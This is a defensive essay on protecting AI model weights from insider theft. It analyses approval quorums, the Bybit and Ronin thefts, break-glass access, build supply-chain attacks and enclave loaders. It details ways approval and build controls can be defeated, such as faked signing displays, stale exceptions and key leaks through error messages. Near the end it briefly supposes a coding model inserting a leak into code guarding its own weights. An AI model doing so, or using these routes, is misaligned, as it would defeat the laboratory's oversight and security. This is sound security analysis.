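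Where policy required the double check, it was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours of work per thousand doses.

Nurses also double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which policy left the choice to them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. This was an observational study, so the nurses who chose to check may have been more careful in general. Still, the result fits the idea that people check better when they think a particular case deserves it.

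Nurses' accounts of checking medication illustrate approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from repeatedly approving the same kind of thing. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's units, calls the second check "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An engineer asked to approve the same colleague's request for the same access every Monday could reason the same way.

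Even in a test, people skip most of a double check. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid while looking for planted hazards. They completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Just under half checked the dosage, and fewer than 30% did each of the other six.

Double checks can still catch errors that one person misses. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested nurses on a simulated patient, with errors planted in the medicines. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, single checkers caught a dosing error 9% of the time and pairs caught it 33% of the time. For a wrong vial, the rates were 54% and 100%. The trial was small, with 43 pairs of nurses, but the pairs were much better at spotting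 a wrong object than a wrong calculation.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of varying quality and too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors or harm more than single checks do. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety body, agreed that high-quality studies were lacking but argued that hospitals should keep using the checks judiciously. Both positions are reasonable, since a shortage of good studies is weak evidence against a practice that staff seldom carry out as intended. Even when checks are independent, people may rely on each other. Nurses in simulations have sometimes checked less carefully when they knew that a colleague would check after them.

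These results apply only partly to a laboratory. Nurses look for honest mistakes, while a thief designs his request to pass, so a laboratory's approvers could easily do worse than the nurses. But they also have an advantage, because every request goes through software, which can enforce steps that a busy ward can't. For example, the software could hide the requester's description of a test program until the approver has read the program and written down what data it sends out.

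The hospital research shows most clearly that a record of approval is poor evidence of a check. In the observational study, a tick-box log would have shown some kind of second check on more than nine doses in ten. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that the research itself often counts documented second checks rather than independent ones. A laboratory's approval log likewise shows that a second person clicked to approve a request, but not whether they checked it independently.

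### Choosing approvers, auditing them and testing them

If approvers grant an average of one request in ten without reading it, the risk depends on who is careless. Every approver might occasionally skip a request, or one approver in ten might read nothing while the rest read everything. In the second case, if requesters choose their own approvers, a thief will ask the one who never reads and will succeed every time. The risk from lone insiders is then back at 6.3%, the same as with no approval rule.

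The simplest remedy is to have the approval software pick the approver at random from a team other than the requester's. That brings the thief's chance back to one in ten for each attempt. It also makes it harder for two friends to arrange to approve each other's requests. However, an approver from another team may understand the work less well, so the laboratory needs a pool of people who can read the relevant code.

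Reducing the number of requests should help as well. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, worked in crowded medicine rooms, had no second nurse free, or thought the check was unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring the check only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do it properly. The laboratory already follows this advice by using a standing rule for routine key releases, so approvers review 26 loader changes a year instead of 400 requests a day.

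In a random audit, a third person later re-reads a sample of approved requests. If auditors re-read one request in five, there is an 89% chance that they will see at least one of a thief's ten dishonest requests. But the audit comes after approval, when the thief may already have copied the weights, and it can then do little to deter the thief except lead to punishment. Audits are more useful for finding careless approvers before a thief does. Four of the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed tested ways of getting nurses to follow the rule. They reported improvement from several methods, including ongoing feedback built into the nurses' routine and audits supported by barcode scanners. The evaluations were limited and inconsistent, and they measured whether nurses made the check, which is easier to improve than how well they make it.

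The security team can directly measure how carefully people review requests by planting some that any attentive reader should refuse, such as one for a test program that writes part of the weights to a file. The KMS is programmed to release nothing for a planted request, even if somebody approves it. The share of planted requests that people approve estimates the share of requests they don't read. If approvers refuse all of 50 planted requests, the true rate of careless approval could still plausibly be 6%. The laboratory needs about 100 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 3%, the point at which carelessness matters less than collusion.

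Nuclear security offers some evidence that testing approvers with planted requests is worthwhile. American nuclear sites must undergo occasional exercises in which mock attackers with laser-tag-style weapons try to get past the guards. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, writes that these exercises have been enormously valuable for finding weaknesses, although the guards always know when a test is taking place. Approvers needn't know, which should make planted requests more realistic. Anthropic already uses decoys called honeypots to expose intruders and hires outside specialists to simulate attacks on its systems. Planted requests would extend this kind of testing to approvers. They would not expose an approver who is himself a thief, since he can refuse every test and then approve his accomplice's request.

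### Approvers who cannot see what they approve

An approver who reads carefully can still approve a theft if her screen shows something other than what she is authorising. This happened in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that required signatures from several people, and it managed the signing through a web application made by another company, Safe. Sygnia and Verichains, two firms that investigated for Bybit, found that two days before the theft, somebody had replaced part of the program that Safe's website sent to users' browsers. The altered program behaved normally unless a transaction involved Bybit's wallet.

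Bybit's signers, including its chief executive, thought they were approving a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets, because that was what the web page showed them. They instead signed an instruction that replaced the sending wallet's controlling code with the thieves' own, which let the thieves empty it without further signatures. About two minutes after the transaction went through, somebody restored the clean version of the web page's code. Safe traced the intrusion to the computer of one of its developers, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

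The signers also used hardware wallets, which are separate devices that hold a signing key and have their own screens. The screens could have exposed the fraud, but they showed the transaction in a form that people can't readily interpret. The company therefore had several honest signers with several keys and devices, but they all relied on one web page to understand what they were signing.

Bybit's signers thought they were approving one action, but they changed the rule that governed all later actions. An employee who controlled the hypothetical laboratory's approval software could trick its policy officers into changing the release policy in much the same way. Their screens would show the removal of an old measurement, while the request they signed would add the measurement of a loader that writes the weights to disc. The change would take effect once three of the five officers signed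 in good faith. The employee would need no accomplice, so whoever maintains the approval software belongs on the list of people who can copy the weights.

Bybit lost its money within minutes, whereas someone who has tampered with a release policy still has to move terabytes of data out of the laboratory, which gives the security team more time. A copied model is harder to notice, though, because nothing goes missing, while anyone can see a theft from a public blockchain. Bybit and similar cases can't be used to estimate how often signing by several people succeeds, because nobody reports a theft that a careful signer prevented.

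To prevent this, each approver's device should take the exact data she will sign, translate it into plain words with software that the approval tool's maintainers don't control, and show her the result. For a policy change, it might list the measurement to be added, the version of the source code it came from, and the model whose key it would unlock. At least two approvers should use different software for this, because otherwise a single altered display could mislead them all.

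Hospital research gives some support for showing people precisely what to check. ECRI reports an experiment in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for errors. Without an explicit prompt to verify the patient's identity, nurses caught 15% of cases in which the medicine was for the wrong patient, compared with 80% with the prompt. The prompt told nurses where to look rather than making them more diligent in general. A display that reads "this change lets new code decrypt the weights" should help approvers in the same way, although no one appears to have tested this on release policies.

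### One person with two credentials

A quorum is a count of signatures, and one person can easily end up controlling several. An officer who leaves for two weeks may lend a colleague their token so that work can continue. An administrator may keep a second account for maintenance, which the approval software treats as a different person. If one person holds two of the five officers' tokens, two people are enough to meet a three-of-five quorum.

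The 2022 theft from Ronin shows how far the real threshold can fall below the official one. Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game *Axie Infinity*. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", which released funds when five of nine computers, called validators, signed the withdrawal. In March 2022, thieves obtained five signatures and took ether and dollar-linked tokens worth about $600 million. The FBI attributed this theft to North Korea too.

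According to Sky Mavis's account of the theft, the company ran four of the nine validators, so the thieves got four signatures by breaking into one organisation. The fifth signature came from the validator of Axie DAO, a separate body of players and investors. In November 2021, when the network was struggling with heavy traffic, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the thieves found and used it three months later.

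At Ronin, attackers met a five-of-nine quorum with one break-in rather than five separate ones. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user complained that he couldn't make a withdrawal.

Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight of nine. That would have stopped this theft, since the thieves had only five signatures, but a higher threshold is a weak remedy if one organisation keeps collecting validators. A more useful measure for each quorum is the smallest number of people who could together produce enough signatures by any route. A laboratory would have to count people who can reset an officer's login, sign on an officer's behalf or get to where a spare token is stored. It can then tie each credential to one named person and have the KMS refuse a second signature from that person, even from a different account.

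An insider can defeat an approval rule the same way the Ronin thieves did, by controlling enough approvals, and may not even have to break in. The invented laboratory's 65 people are employees rather than validators, but a key administrator covering for two absent officers already has the approvals that the thieves at Ronin, who came from outside, needed months of opportunity to find.

### Approvers who fail together

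The 0.20% figure for collusion assumes that the two people are compromised independently. But a single event can disable several supposedly separate safeguards, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Two approvers may both give in to pressure from the same manager. If their laptops run the same management software, one attack on it could compromise them both. Bybit's signers failed together because they all relied on the same web page.

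Even a small shared risk can exceed the risk from collusion. Suppose the invented laboratory's approval software has a 0.5% chance of being under an attacker's control at some point in the year, and that such an attacker could forge or misrepresent every approval. Requiring three people to be involved instead of two would reduce the chance of enough separate compromises among the 65 from 0.20% to about 0.004%, but it would not change the 0.5% risk from the software. The laboratory would gain far more by giving approvers separate software than by adding a third signature.

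Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, described a more general version of this problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, many people in the United States called for more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure, and explained three ways redundancy can backfire. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints much of the argument.

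Sagan used aircraft engines to illustrate one mechanism, which he called common-mode error. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the others. He assumed that 40% of engine failures are of this destructive kind. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing during a flight, the chance of losing the aircraft is 1.00% with one engine, 0.80% with two and 1.20% with three. The third engine increases the risk because the aircraft rarely needs it, and it adds another chance of an explosion or fire.

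Approvers can become thieves, as guards sometimes do. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. A well-designed quorum limits the damage because an approver who can't also make requests needs an accomplice to make one. This protection is weakened if the laboratory gives approvers copies of the weights or wide access to its systems so that they can judge requests.

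Another of Sagan's mechanisms is social shirking, in which people put in less effort because they believe that others will catch what they miss. This can happen with a second approver but not with a mechanical backup. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. He suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the reason. Zhao and colleagues add that junior nurses in hospitals may hesitate to question what a senior nurse has prepared. A young engineer asked to approve a director's request would be in a similar position.

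How much shirking matters depends on how quickly attention falls as people are added. Sagan supposed that one guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. Bunn replied that nobody had public data on the size of the effect and that a proportional loss was more plausible. If "effectiveness" is the chance that a reviewer notices a malicious request, their assumptions give the following chances that at least one reviewer notices:

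| Reviewers | Each extra person costs everyone 15 points (Sagan) | Each extra person cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% (Bunn) | The same, by 5% (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |

A second reviewer helps under all three assumptions. A third reviewer does slight harm or gives a small or moderate benefit, depending on a number that nobody has measured. Bunn also pointed out that a larger staff can improve security by making a two-person rule possible. Sagan acknowledged that his argument was a warning and didn't show that adding guards was wrong. For a laboratory, the disagreement supports using two attentive approvers and running planted tests to find out whether a third would help.

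Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of Sagan's mechanisms in a generic guard force. In the simulation, common-mode error made security fall as the force grew, and shirking made the decline worse. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they do little to settle the disagreement between Sagan and Bunn.

Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. His example was the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after seals in one of its rockets failed in the cold. Four managers at the company that made the rocket at first supported a delay, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a backup seal. But the cold had stiffened both seals. Other scholars explain the launch differently; the sociologist Diane Vaughan emphasised how NASA's procedures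 had gradually made abnormal results seem acceptable. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, overcompensation did no harm by itself but left the system more exposed to common-mode error.

A laboratory would probably overcompensate by lengthening its access list. Once every request needs a partner, managers may see little harm in letting more people make requests, but the list still needs to be short because the risk grows with its length. If the list grew from 65 people to 130, the chance that at least two were compromised would rise almost fourfold, from 0.20% to 0.77%, and the risk from unread requests would double to 1.3%.

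The laboratory can make approvers less likely to fail together by choosing them from different teams, with different managers, and giving them devices that different administrators maintain. No study has measured how much this would help. The expected benefit follows from the arithmetic of joint failure and from cases such as Bybit, in which one compromised component shared by the approvers defeated the approval process even though they were honest.

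### Exceptions that never expire

Ronin's forgotten permission was an exception, which is permission to skip a control for a particular reason. The reason is usually sensible. For example, a test system can't handle the approval software, or a researcher has a deadline while every approver is at a conference. The exception then stays in place after it is needed, because the person who asked for it has no incentive to give it up and everyone else forgets it exists.

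Norman added a fourth problem to Sagan's three, the problem of the dedicated worker. If security gets in the way of the job, the most dedicated employees will bypass it, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. They aren't disloyal, and more training won't necessarily stop them. On this view, a growing number of exceptions is a sign that the normal procedure is too slow or awkward, and refusing new ones will only push staff towards workarounds that nobody records.

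Even a few exceptions a month add up quickly if they don't expire. Suppose the invented laboratory grants two a month, each letting one person reach the weights without a partner. If each lasts a week, an exception will be in force a little less than half the time. If none ever expires, and each goes to a different person, 24 people could act alone by the end of the first year. The chance that at least one of them is compromised in the following year is 2.4%, twelve times the collusion figure.

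Anthropic has reported exceptions to its own security controls. In its May 2025 description of the protections for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the steps it was still taking. It also planned to better measure whether staff resolve exceptions on time. The company doesn't give the number of exceptions or explain which controls they affected, so they may not have involved access to the weights. Anthropic deserves credit for mentioning them, since descriptions of controls usually leave out who is exempt.

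The remedy is to have the KMS end every exception on a fixed date unless two people renew it. At Ronin, somebody forgot to remove a permission, and it stayed in place for three months. With automatic expiry, it would have ended anyway, and at worst an engineer would have had to ask for it again. The laboratory should also recognize that anyone with a live exception can copy the weights alone.

### Emergency bypass

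Laboratories also need a way to act when approvers are unreachable and a delay would do serious harm. Break-glass access lets someone skip normal approval in these cases, with a review afterwards. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass, which anyone can break, though not without being noticed.

Suppose three senior engineers at the invented laboratory can each release the key alone in an emergency. With *p* at 0.001, the chance that at least one of them is compromised in a year is 0.3%, already higher than the risk of collusion among all 65. These three would also be obvious targets for a foreign intelligence service. If *p* were 0.01 for each of them, the chance would be 3.0%.

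A thief who is a server administrator may be able to create an emergency by causing an outage. An honest engineer under pressure to restore the service may then bypass two-person approval, as the thief intended. Zhao and colleagues note that nurses are less likely to follow the double-checking rule when work is urgent, and there is little reason to expect engineers to behave differently.

The laboratory can make the bypass much less dangerous by limiting what it does. In most emergencies a service has stopped, and to restart it the KMS only has to release the key to a loader that the officers have already approved. The bypass can permit only that release, without letting anyone obtain plaintext weights or add a new measurement to the policy. If any one officer can already withdraw a measurement, the laboratory can respond to a flaw in the loader without using the bypass.

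Some situations, such as the loss of the KMS itself, may still require a wider bypass. For these, the laboratory can store the necessary tokens in two safes that no single person can open, so that even the emergency route needs two people, and have the system alert the whole security team as soon as anyone uses it. An immediate alarm is far more useful than a review the next morning. Copying two terabytes over a link that carries one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, so someone alerted at once has time to cut the connection, but the copy would be finished before a morning review.

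## The people who write and build the code inside the enclave

In the hypothetical laboratory, 15 engineers write the code that runs inside the enclave, and 12 build staff turn it into the program that the servers run. The KMS gives the decryption key to this program every time a server starts, so none of these 27 people needs to steal it. Attestation doesn't show that the program is free of malicious code, so anyone who can change the program before the laboratory approves it can reach the weights.

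Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one of the companies sharing an enclave builds the program alone, the others can't be sure that company added nothing to it. The same problem arises inside a laboratory when one team builds the program alone.

The program's settings matter as much as its code. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on using enclaves to audit AI models confidentially, gives the example of an enclave that runs a remote-login service with its firewall off. An administrator could log in and change the code after the hardware has signed the measurement.

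A leak can also be very small. The loader holds the 32-byte data key as well as the weights, and an engineer who has a copy of the encrypted file needs only the key to read the weights. The key would fit in a single error message, so a limit on outgoing data that makes copying two terabytes slow would not prevent this leak.

### One change on its way to the servers

Suppose an engineer wants the loader to start faster by decrypting several pieces of the model at once. Her change is 400 lines long, and it reaches the servers like this:

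| Step | Who could insert a leak | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer writes the change | The engineer, or someone who controls her workstation | A reviewer who reads every line |
| A colleague reviews it | An accomplice, or an administrator of the code repository who turns off the review rule | A second reviewer picked at random; an alert when anybody changes the rule |
| A build machine turns the source code into a program | Build staff, or whoever supplies the compiler and libraries | A separate team that builds the program again and compares the results |
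| A signing service signs the program | Anyone who can get a different program signed | A KMS that checks the measurement as well as the signature |
| The laboratory publishes the measurement | Anyone who can publish the measurement of a different program | Anyone who rebuilds the program and compares measurements |
| Officers add the measurement to the release policy | Anyone who can mislead enough officers | A KMS that refuses measurements the laboratory hasn't published |

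Code review is the main protection against a compromised engineer, because the later steps check only that the servers run the code she wrote. With *p* at 0.001, the chance that at least one of the 15 authors is compromised in a year is 1.5%. If a reviewer misses a well-hidden leak half the time (an invented figure), the risk falls to about 0.75% with one reviewer and 0.37% with two whose mistakes are independent. Reviewers who approve out of habit would catch fewer leaks.

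Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had tightened review for repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. It required additional reviews on some changes, made particular teams responsible for critical parts of the code, and required engineers to sign their commits (recorded changes to the source code) cryptographically. An intruder who has an engineer's password but not her signing key can't submit code under her name. If the engineer is the thief, the signature only provides evidence afterwards. It may not help if an intruder controls her workstation and can use her key.

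Relying on the finished program's signature can bypass all this. Intel's enclaves report both a measurement and a signer identity, which the processor derives from the developer's public key. A laboratory could avoid updating its policy for each new version by configuring its KMS to accept the signer identity alone. But the KMS would then accept anything signed with that key, including unreviewed programs and old versions with known flaws, so anyone who could use the key could reach the weights.

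A laboratory can also make leaks harder to hide by restricting what the program can send out. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that run AI requests too demanding for its customers' devices. These servers have no remote-login tool, no interactive debugging and no general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave a server, after several independent layers of review. Apple designed this restriction to protect users' data, but it would also protect weights. An engineer couldn't put the data key in an error message without changing the list of permitted outputs, and a reviewer could check that short list first.

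### A small loader or a full serving stack

The number of people who could insert a leak depends heavily on how much software the enclave contains. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the protected virtual machine contains the whole inference runtime, and NVIDIA's examples, vLLM and Triton, are large programs for serving models. *Double Blind Evals* lists what else people have to trust in this kind of enclave: the firmware, the operating system kernel, the program that starts the other programs, and the software that runs packaged applications. The application often includes PyTorch, a library for running neural networks. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code, although any one build uses only a fraction of them.

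In the mid-2025 design from Anthropic, only a small loader sees decrypted data, so engineers can change the rest of the server often without weakening the protection. With invented numbers, the two designs compare as follows:

| | Small loader | Full serving stack |
|---|---|---|
| Source code inside the enclave | 20,000 lines | 10 million lines |
| Time for one person to read it all, at 200 lines an hour | 100 hours | 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years |
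| New versions a year | 26 | 250 |
| Lines changed in each version | 400 | 2,000 |
| Time for one person to read a year's changes | 52 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Employees who write the code | 15 | 115 |
| Chance that at least one of them is compromised in a year, with *p* = 0.001 | 1.5% | 10.9% |

Two people could read the whole loader in a few weeks and keep up with its changes alongside their other work. Nobody could read the full stack, and keeping up with its changes would take more than one person working full time. The laboratory would have to trust most of that code on the grounds that other organisations use it too.

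The 100 additional authors come from the 355 researchers and engineers whom the laboratory had moved to permitted interfaces. Putting the full stack in the enclave would let those 100 authors copy the weights again, although the access list would not change.

The small loader in Anthropic's design acts as a "virtual accelerator", which receives programs from the rest of the server and runs them on the real accelerator. Those programs do the arithmetic on the plaintext weights, so a malicious one could hide parts of the weights in its results. To guard against this, the loader accepts only programs signed by a secure continuous integration server, a machine that automatically builds and tests code. This is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed any program that runs. The people who write these programs and the people who administer that server should therefore be counted among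 those who could reach the weights, even if the loader and its measurement stay the same for months.

A small loader also needs an operating system and a driver for the accelerator, and outsiders write most of that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to start from an empty software image, add only the libraries the enclave needs, and audit each one.

### Matching the program to its source code

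Even if reviewers read every line of the loader's source code and find nothing wrong, the servers could still run something else, because the processor measures the finished program rather than its source. *Dstack* (2025), a paper on running packaged applications in enclaves, points out that attestation can't establish whether a program matches its claimed source. The build staff could exploit this gap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for attackers and describe three ways to close the gap.

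The strongest check is a reproducible build, in which the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same program, bit for bit. Two teams build the program separately and compare the results. Every stage has to be reproducible. The stages are usually compiling the code, packing it into a container image (a bundle of an application and its libraries) and converting that into an enclave image.

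If the invented laboratory divides its 12 build staff into two teams of six with separate machines, adding a leak during the build takes a compromised person on each team. With *p* at 0.001 and independent compromises, the chance of that in a year is about 1 in 28,000, compared with 1.2% when any of the 12 could act alone. No build employee can then copy the weights alone, provided the KMS accepts a program only when both teams' results match. The split doesn't reduce the risk from the engineers who write the code, because both teams would build a leak that was already in the source.

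Both teams could also use the same compromised tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that a vendor's website delivered tools for building enclaves over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them. If both teams had used the altered tools, they would have built matching programs that contained the attacker's code.

When a build isn't reproducible, analysts fall back on binary analysis, using tools such as BinDiff to compare the compiled program with its source. This takes more judgement than comparing two hashes, because compilers rearrange code in many harmless ways, and a few instructions would be enough to leak 32 bytes.

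The remaining option is to use a program that an outside organisation or open-source project has built and checked by either of these methods. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that somebody must still verify that the checks are genuine. A laboratory that did this would no longer depend on its own programmers and build staff for that program, but would depend on people it doesn't employ and can't screen.

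### How often builds are reproducible

Reproducible builds are rare among enclave programs. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 active projects from two cloud marketplaces and a public list of open-source enclave software. Only 27 provided both source code and something to compare a new build with. The researchers tried to rebuild all 27 and obtained a matching measurement for ten, three of them only after the developers supplied unpublished information. The other 105 projects, or 91%, were not reproducible.

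Most of the causes the researchers could identify were mundane. A Microsoft framework called CCF matched only when they built it in a folder with the same name as the one on Microsoft's build machine. Two other projects generated a new security certificate during each build and included it in the measured program, so no two builds could match. The researchers found no inherently hard technical obstacle and concluded that better documentation would fix most of the problems.

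Among the 84 non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools designed for reproducibility, such as Bazel and Nix, were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 whose main build tool the researchers couldn't determine. These numbers are small, and teams that choose such tools probably care more about reproducibility to begin with. Ten of the 12 developers the researchers interviewed said that they neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility during development.

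A laboratory should be able to do better than this, because its second build team can get the folder names, settings and exact library versions that outsiders have to guess. But the study covered programs for enclaves on central processors, and accelerator software is harder to reproduce. NVIDIA supplies only compiled versions of many libraries that its GPUs need, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them from source. A laboratory can record each library's hash and confirm that both teams used the same file, but that doesn't show what the file does. No developer appears to have published a reproducible build of a complete accelerator software stack. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* treats evidence of reproducible builds as something high-assurance deployments may ask for, not as a normal requirement.

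### Building the program inside another enclave

An attestable build is another way to limit the build staff's power. The build runs inside an enclave, and the hardware signs a record of its inputs and outputs. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a version for private code. The builder hashes the source code and build settings, builds and measures the program, and issues an attestation that links all three. Someone who trusts the builder can then confirm that a measurement came from a particular version of the source code without seeing the code.

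This doesn't require bit-for-bit matches, so it would suit accelerator software that a laboratory can't reproduce, though it wouldn't reveal what is inside a supplier's precompiled library. The reviewers would have to approve the build settings as well as the source code, since anyone who could change the settings might substitute a different compiler or library.

*Kettle* (2026), another paper on attestable builds, explains that reproducible builds need very little trust but require somebody to reconstruct the program exactly, whereas attestable builds avoid this work by trusting the enclave's hardware. Attestable builds also require trust in the builder, which is itself a program that somebody had to build. One earlier system's developers recommended making the first builder reproducible, but left that step for future work. This seems manageable for a laboratory, because the builder is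 one fairly small program that should rarely change. The hardware remains a weakness, because an attacker who extracted a chip's signing secret, as researchers have done with one older generation of AMD chips, could forge the record of a build.

### SLSA levels and public logs

Software companies often describe the security of their builds with a framework called SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Its three main build levels mostly concern provenance, which is a record of where a program came from:

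- Level 1 requires the build to produce a record of how, and from which source code, it made the program.
- Level 2 requires a dedicated build service to create and sign that record.
- Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from each other and to keep its signing key away from any build steps that developers write.

At SLSA Level 3, the invented laboratory's 15 code authors would find it very hard to forge a record for a program built from unreviewed code. The people who administer the build service could still forge one, because SLSA's build levels assume that the service is trustworthy and don't require anyone to rebuild the program. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it used SLSA in its build pipeline, but didn't say which level.

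Apple has gone further and committed to publishing the measurement of all code on its Private Cloud Compute servers in a transparency log, a public list from which it can't remove an entry without outsiders being able to detect it. Apple also promised to publish each production software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update came out. A customer's phone encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements appear in the log, so Apple can't use an unlisted program to read requests, even by mistake.

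In October 2024, MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* reported that Apple had released source code for only some components. Outsiders therefore can't rebuild the whole system and must partly rely on analysing the compiled programs. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download the software for each release and run it in a virtual machine.

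A laboratory could do the same with its KMS in place of the phone. The KMS would release the key only to an enclave whose measurement had been in the log for, say, two days. An employee who wanted to run a malicious loader would have to publish its measurement first, which would give others time to ask where it came from. The laboratory wouldn't need to publish its code, because a hash reveals almost nothing about the program. But somebody would have to compare each entry with a separate build. Without that check, the log would mainly help investigators after a theft.

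### SolarWinds and xz

The best-known attack on a build system involved SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software. Intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had entered its systems by September 2019. They installed a program on its build machine. When a build started, the program replaced one source file with an altered version, then put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates as usual and sent them out from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed them.

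FireEye, a security company that used the software, discovered the attack in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. This was about 15 months after the intruders got in and nine months after the first tampered updates went out. Code review and signed commits could not have caught the change, because the altered file was never in the source repository. Level 3 of SLSA would have made the attack harder, but intruders with full control of the build service might still have succeeded. If its builds were reproducible, SolarWinds could have found the change before the first tampered update went out by rebuilding the program on a separate, clean machine and comparing the two versions.

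The attack on xz, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, exploited trust in a person. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021, did useful work for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, this person released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could let the attacker take control of computers through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first of these releases, while investigating why logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual.

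A reproducible build would not necessarily have exposed the xz backdoor. The release package contained an extra script that activated the backdoor, and anyone who built from that package would have got the same malicious program. Comparing the package with the project's public repository would have exposed the script. However, the backdoor's main code was in the repository, disguised as test data, and only an independent reviewer with the power to block a maintainer's changes could have kept it out. A laboratory can't require such a review in every outside project it relies on, but it can rely on fewer of them. The xz backdoor targeted a remote-login service, so it would not have worked in an enclave without one.

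In both cases, someone outside the organisation that released the tampered software discovered the tampering. A public attack on thousands of computers gives many outsiders a chance to notice something odd. A malicious loader would run only on the laboratory's own servers, so the laboratory's staff would have to find it.

### Code that models write and review

So far this section has assumed that people write and review the code. According to Gekker and colleagues, AI generated about half of the new code at Google by early 2026. They report that current AI systems often produce insecure code, and that AI increasingly writes build settings, cloud configurations and security policies. A mistake in these files can be more dangerous than one in the application, since one wrong line in a release policy could give the key to the wrong program.

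A signed commit gives less assurance when a model writes the code, because the signature shows which engineer's key approved the change, but she may not have read all of it. Someone who could alter the coding model or its standing instructions might get the same leak into many engineers' work, and each change would carry an honest person's signature. Suppose that 20 people at the invented laboratory, none among the 15 authors, can change those instructions. The number of people who could write a leak into the loader then rises from 15 to 35, and the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 1.5% to 3.4%. The model itself might also insert a leak, and a laboratory that uses its best model for programming may be using it to write the software that guards that model's own weights.

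In May 2025, Anthropic said it was also using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that the new rules wouldn't slow its engineers down too much. This made it quicker to re-check small updates to changes that people had already approved. This is a cautious use of AI review, but a thief could try to make a malicious change look small and routine. Models have advantages as reviewers because they don't get bored and can re-read the entire loader for every new version.

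The main weakness of AI reviewers is that they can miss the same leaks. In the earlier example, adding a second reviewer halved the risk from authors, from 0.75% to 0.37%, because the two reviewers missed different leaks. Two copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same ones, and if their mistakes were identical, the risk would stay at 0.75%. A model may also be poor at seeing flaws it wrote itself. Using a model from another developer should help, although models trained on similar data may still miss some of the same leaks. No developer appears to have published figures on how often AI reviewers catch deliberately hidden leaks.

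A laboratory that puts only a small loader in its enclave does not have to depend on AI reviewers. Two engineers, each spending 52 hours a year, can read every change to the loader, whether a person or a model wrote it, and use AI review as an extra check. Reviewing the full serving stack would take each reviewer 2,500 hours a year, so a laboratory that put the full stack in its enclave would probably leave much of the reading to models.

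## The people who administer keys and release policies

The laboratory can lose the weights even if two engineers read every line of the loader, because its KMS could still give the key to another program. The KMS follows the release policy, a short text file, to decide which programs get the key. Anyone who can edit that file can decrypt the model, even if the policy gives them no right to use the key.

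### How an edit becomes a decryption

AWS's *Default key policy* separates a key's users, who can encrypt and decrypt with it, from its administrators, who can manage it but can't use it. It also warns that administrators can change the policy to give themselves permission to use the key.

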